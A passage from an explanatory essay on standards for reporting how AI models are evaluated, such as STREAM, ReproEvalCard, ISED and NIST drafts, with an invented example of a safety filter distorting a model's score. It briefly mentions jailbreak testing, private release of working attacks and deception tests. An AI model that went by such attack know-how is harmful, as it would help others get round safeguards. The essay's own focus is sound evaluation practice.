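
None of the four standards lists few-shot examples separately, and only Evaluation Cards names the reasoning mode. The standards also cover the evaluation date poorly. ISED covers when the evaluator created the dataset, but not when they ran the model.

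The gaps in ReproEvalCard come partly from how Pattnayak and Bhatia built it. They kept a field only if at least a quarter of the papers they audited had left it out or described it poorly. This bases the form on evidence, but they checked the papers for eight items chosen in advance, so a setting they didn't check for could not be included.

STREAM gives half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and one point for meeting its fuller description. For the model version, the minimum is to state which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were in place. A developer that tested only an earlier version earns the full point by also estimating how much its abilities differ from the released model's, either by running both models on a benchmark that neither has saturated or by describing the difference in words. xAI's disclosure that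 it tested a "near-final release checkpoint" of Grok 4 Fast would probably earn the half point, since the model card gives no such estimate.

STREAM is less strict about judges. McCaslin and colleagues give "GPT-4o" as an example of an acceptable answer to which model did the grading, but that product name covers several snapshots. To earn the full point, a report must state any modifications and any details that could affect a replication. Those details ought to include the snapshot, but the example makes it easy to leave out.

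### One invented result under each standard

Suppose a developer reports that its model, Tern, scored 34% on 200 open-ended virology questions. Experts scored 40%, so the developer concludes that Tern is below expert level. Another developer reports 46% for its own model, Plover, on the same questions.

Tern ran once, at low reasoning effort, with a temperature of 1 and a limit of 4,000 tokens. A safety filter blocked 30 of the questions, and the LLM judge marked those replies wrong. Plover's developer had switched its filter off. Without the filter, Tern would have scored 41.5% if it had answered half of the blocked questions correctly. That is above the experts' score and 4.5 points below Plover's, a gap well within the noise for two tests of this size.

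With a completed ReproEvalCard, a reader would know Tern's version, temperature, token limit, prompts and judge, and that the score came from one run. They would have to guess the reasoning effort, but could repeat almost everything else. If they used the developer's ordinary service, the same filter would block the same questions, and the score might well be near 34% again. The reader would have confirmed the number without learning that a filter had produced part of it, and could not tell that Plover's test was different.

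STREAM, by contrast, would require the developer to state that the filter was on, which is enough to make a reader doubt the comparisons with experts and with Plover. Rerunning the test would be harder, because the summary checklist asks for elicitation techniques "in sufficient detail" without specifying what these include. McCaslin and colleagues accept that even a very detailed report may not allow replication, since the developer may have used a private model version, scaffold or set of questions.

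Evaluation Cards would show Tern's low reasoning effort but not the filter. The software compares the setups behind different scores, so it could flag a mismatch if Plover had run at high effort. A developer following ISED could disclose both the effort setting and the filter under "any other settings that could modulate evaluation results", or omit both and still believe it had complied. But ISED also calls for a confidence interval, which for 34% on 200 questions runs from about 28% to 41%. The interval alone would show readers that Tern was not clearly below the experts.

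A developer that filled in both STREAM and ReproEvalCard, and also reported the reasoning effort and the date, would give readers most of what they need for either purpose.

### Standards still in draft

VERSIO-AI v1.2, from Gringras and Salahshoor, is a 13-item checklist for a common kind of study, which tests a named off-the-shelf model on a task in a field such as medicine or law. Its items are based on the settings they use to describe how a model was tested. Medicine already has several reporting guidelines for AI, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials and TRIPOD-LLM, with 19 main items and 50 sub-items, for language models used for prediction. None covers an ordinary test of a chatbot on exam questions. Gringras and Salahshoor want VERSIO-AI's items added to such guidelines where one applies, and used alone where none does. They call the checklist a candidate specification and opened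 it for 60 days of public comment.

NIST, the American standards agency, has a broader document in draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not seem to have finalised it. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that builds on the draft and still links to the January version.

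Also in July, NIST published a draft template for documenting models in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). In the basic template, the whole evaluation section is optional, so a developer could conform to it without reporting any tests. A more detailed default version recommends including the section and saying which methods were automatic and which relied on people. The template defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes the filters around it and would make it easy to overlook the setting that mattered most for Tern.

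These documents leave out many safety tests. STREAM does not cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, and the network's guide excludes those as well as tests of agents and of how a model tends to behave. According to a comment from Princeton that quotes it, NIST's draft focuses on measuring capabilities, although many of its practices also apply to other properties. Refusal rates, sycophancy scores and attack success rates therefore get the least specific guidance, even though changes in settings have reversed findings about all three.

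### Full prompts, several configurations and vetted readers

The standards differ in how much of the prompt a report should print. ReproEvalCard calls for the templates or instructions. STREAM gives half a point for a short description of the grading instructions, and for the full point it requires one example of the judge's prompt, which the developer may redact. McCaslin and colleagues kept STREAM's demands low on purpose, so that safety teams could meet many criteria in a few sentences. This approach suits someone judging whether a test was sensible, but anyone who wants to rerun the test needs the exact text, because a description does not record the spacing and punctuation that can change a small model's score.

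STREAM also requires all the information to appear in one document. If a benchmark's own paper gives expert scores and the developer's report does not repeat them, the developer gets no credit for them. This saves readers from searching several documents, but it counts some disclosed facts as missing, such as the deception-test methods that Google published in a separate paper.

Evaluators also choose whether to report one configuration or several. The International Network's guide separates grading from generation, meaning the prompts and settings that produce the replies. It says evaluators should always use the same criteria and graders for every model, but whether to use the same prompts depends on the purpose. If the aim is to find out what each model can do, a prompt that suits only one of two models "tells you little" about the other.

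That advice resolves much of the dispute over fair comparisons, but using one grader is not enough, because a grader can make different errors on different models. The guide also tells evaluators to check automatic grades against human grades on a representative sample.

Evaluators who tune prompts for each model also need to report that tuning. The guide asks them to record every round, including what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. A reader with that record could see whether a developer stopped tuning as soon as a dangerous-capability score looked low enough. STREAM's item on results under alternative conditions would cover some of this information, but neither ReproEvalCard nor the settings that Evaluation Cards checks would capture the tuning record.

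STREAM relies on attestation to handle secrecy, while ISED proposes three levels of disclosure much like the Frontier Model Forum's. For a jailbreak test, the public would get a general description of the data and setup, and only people who can fix the problem or oversee the fix would get the working attacks. ISED also proposes keeping part of every benchmark private, preferably with an impartial third party, so that someone can check whether a model was trained on the public part. It adds that the private part may need to be large, because developers can generate new training questions from the public questions.

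Where the questions must stay private, ISED wants evaluators to describe how they made and validated them, and possibly to publish artificial examples.

### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a legal standard for test settings. It is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network's guide, an appendix on safety and security requires that model evaluations be reproducible and that their results be valid both within the test and outside it. A developer can hardly show that a test is reproducible without recording its settings. But signatories send their full model reports only to the EU's AI Office and must publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks, so the public may not see the settings.

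California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new model. They must also state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The act does not list test settings, so a developer could comply with a summary that omits all ten.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further in one respect, requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, though not to publish those records. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law.

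The developers' own commitments are no more specific. McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to publish "the scope of testing performed", its capability evaluations and its reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic commits to publish "key information" about its evaluations. Both companies could meet these commitments without reporting a model snapshot or a token limit.

Nobody is obliged to follow NIST's documents. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that "shall" in their template only marks what is required to claim conformity with it. NIST plans to submit the final text to the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work, and it could become a voluntary international standard.

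### Who uses the standards

There is little evidence that these standards have changed what people report, partly because several are so new. VERSIO-AI is still a candidate, and Gringras and Salahshoor only propose that journals, peer reviewers and funders enforce it. The six published articles they list as good examples show that authors can report their settings well, but not that the checklist persuaded them to. Comments from AI companies helped shape STREAM, but commenting on a draft does not commit a company to following it.

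Every Eval Ever has the widest visible use, with results from 30 organisations. However, much of its material comes from converted logs, so an organisation can appear in the collection without choosing to follow any standard. Most of the records have empty settings fields, which also suggests that appearing in the collection is weak evidence of following a standard.

Older checklists have a mixed record. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. McCaslin and colleagues call it perhaps the most successful example, and say that conferences have widely adopted requirements for authors to describe their models, data, code and procedures. Yet most of the papers that Pattnayak and Bhatia sampled, partly from NeurIPS and other leading conferences, left out the seeds and the number of runs.

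Those omissions show that a paper can pass through a conference with a checklist and still leave out what a reader needs to repeat the test. They do not prove that checklists fail, because, as Pattnayak and Bhatia point out, earlier checklists concentrated on training, data and code, and paid little attention to how researchers ran their evaluations.

### The case against more checklists

The most common objection is the staff time and money that documentation takes, which Amironesei and Dunietz list along with the delay it can add to a release. Thorough documents are also harder to keep up to date, and long ones can overwhelm the people they are meant to help. Filling in a new form also takes time away from testing.

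This objection is weak for most of the ten settings. These settings fit in a few sentences, and an evaluator who has run the test already knows most of them. Amironesei and Dunietz add that documentation can speed up later work, because teams spend less time looking for information. The objection is stronger for a record of every discarded prompt, or for a study comparing hundreds of people's grades with a judge's.

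Reuel and colleagues complain that each new form asks evaluators to copy information they have already put in a model card or paper, and that the completed forms end up in separate places where nobody can compare them. They say evaluators have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. Another checklist would add to the problem if its fields overlapped with those of earlier ones, and the four standards in the table already overlap a good deal.

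Authors can also fill in a form without telling readers anything useful. They can answer a question about elicitation with "we used standard elicitation methods", or a question about temperature with "default". McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with concrete ones. For example, instead of asking whether a report describes how the developer made the test, they would ask about the question-writers' experience and whether anyone independent had reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two real model reports with a late draft, then rewrote criteria in response. This should help, but someone still has to judge each answer. ISED warns that a rigid format can also encourage gaming.

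Fixed lists also go out of date. A checklist written in 2023 would not have included reasoning mode, and one written today will probably miss settings that developers add later. Evaluators can reduce this problem by publishing the whole configuration file, since new settings appear in it even if no one has revised the standard.

The most promising answer to the objections about effort and adoption is to have software record the settings. A harness needs the temperature, token limit and prompt to run a test, so it can save them with no extra effort. Every Eval Ever has converters for logs from HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect. Reuel and colleagues designed Evaluation Cards so that a partial record is still useful, and left out anything that authors would not normally publish.

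Their software also records which test a score belongs to. In their example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on MATH-500, a subset of the benchmark. Without this record, a reader could compare that figure with a score on the full set.

A harness can automatically log only what passes through it, so its logs cannot show which snapshot a provider served under an undated name, or whether the provider filtered the questions. The logs also omit why the evaluator chose a setting. Readers can see earlier attempts with other prompts only if the evaluator publishes those logs too. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made before a run, such as commitments about the protocol, to preregistration.

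Software can record evaluation settings automatically, but a developer must still choose to release the record. If an evaluator would rather not disclose the settings, readers depend on a journal, regulator or customer refusing to accept the score without them.
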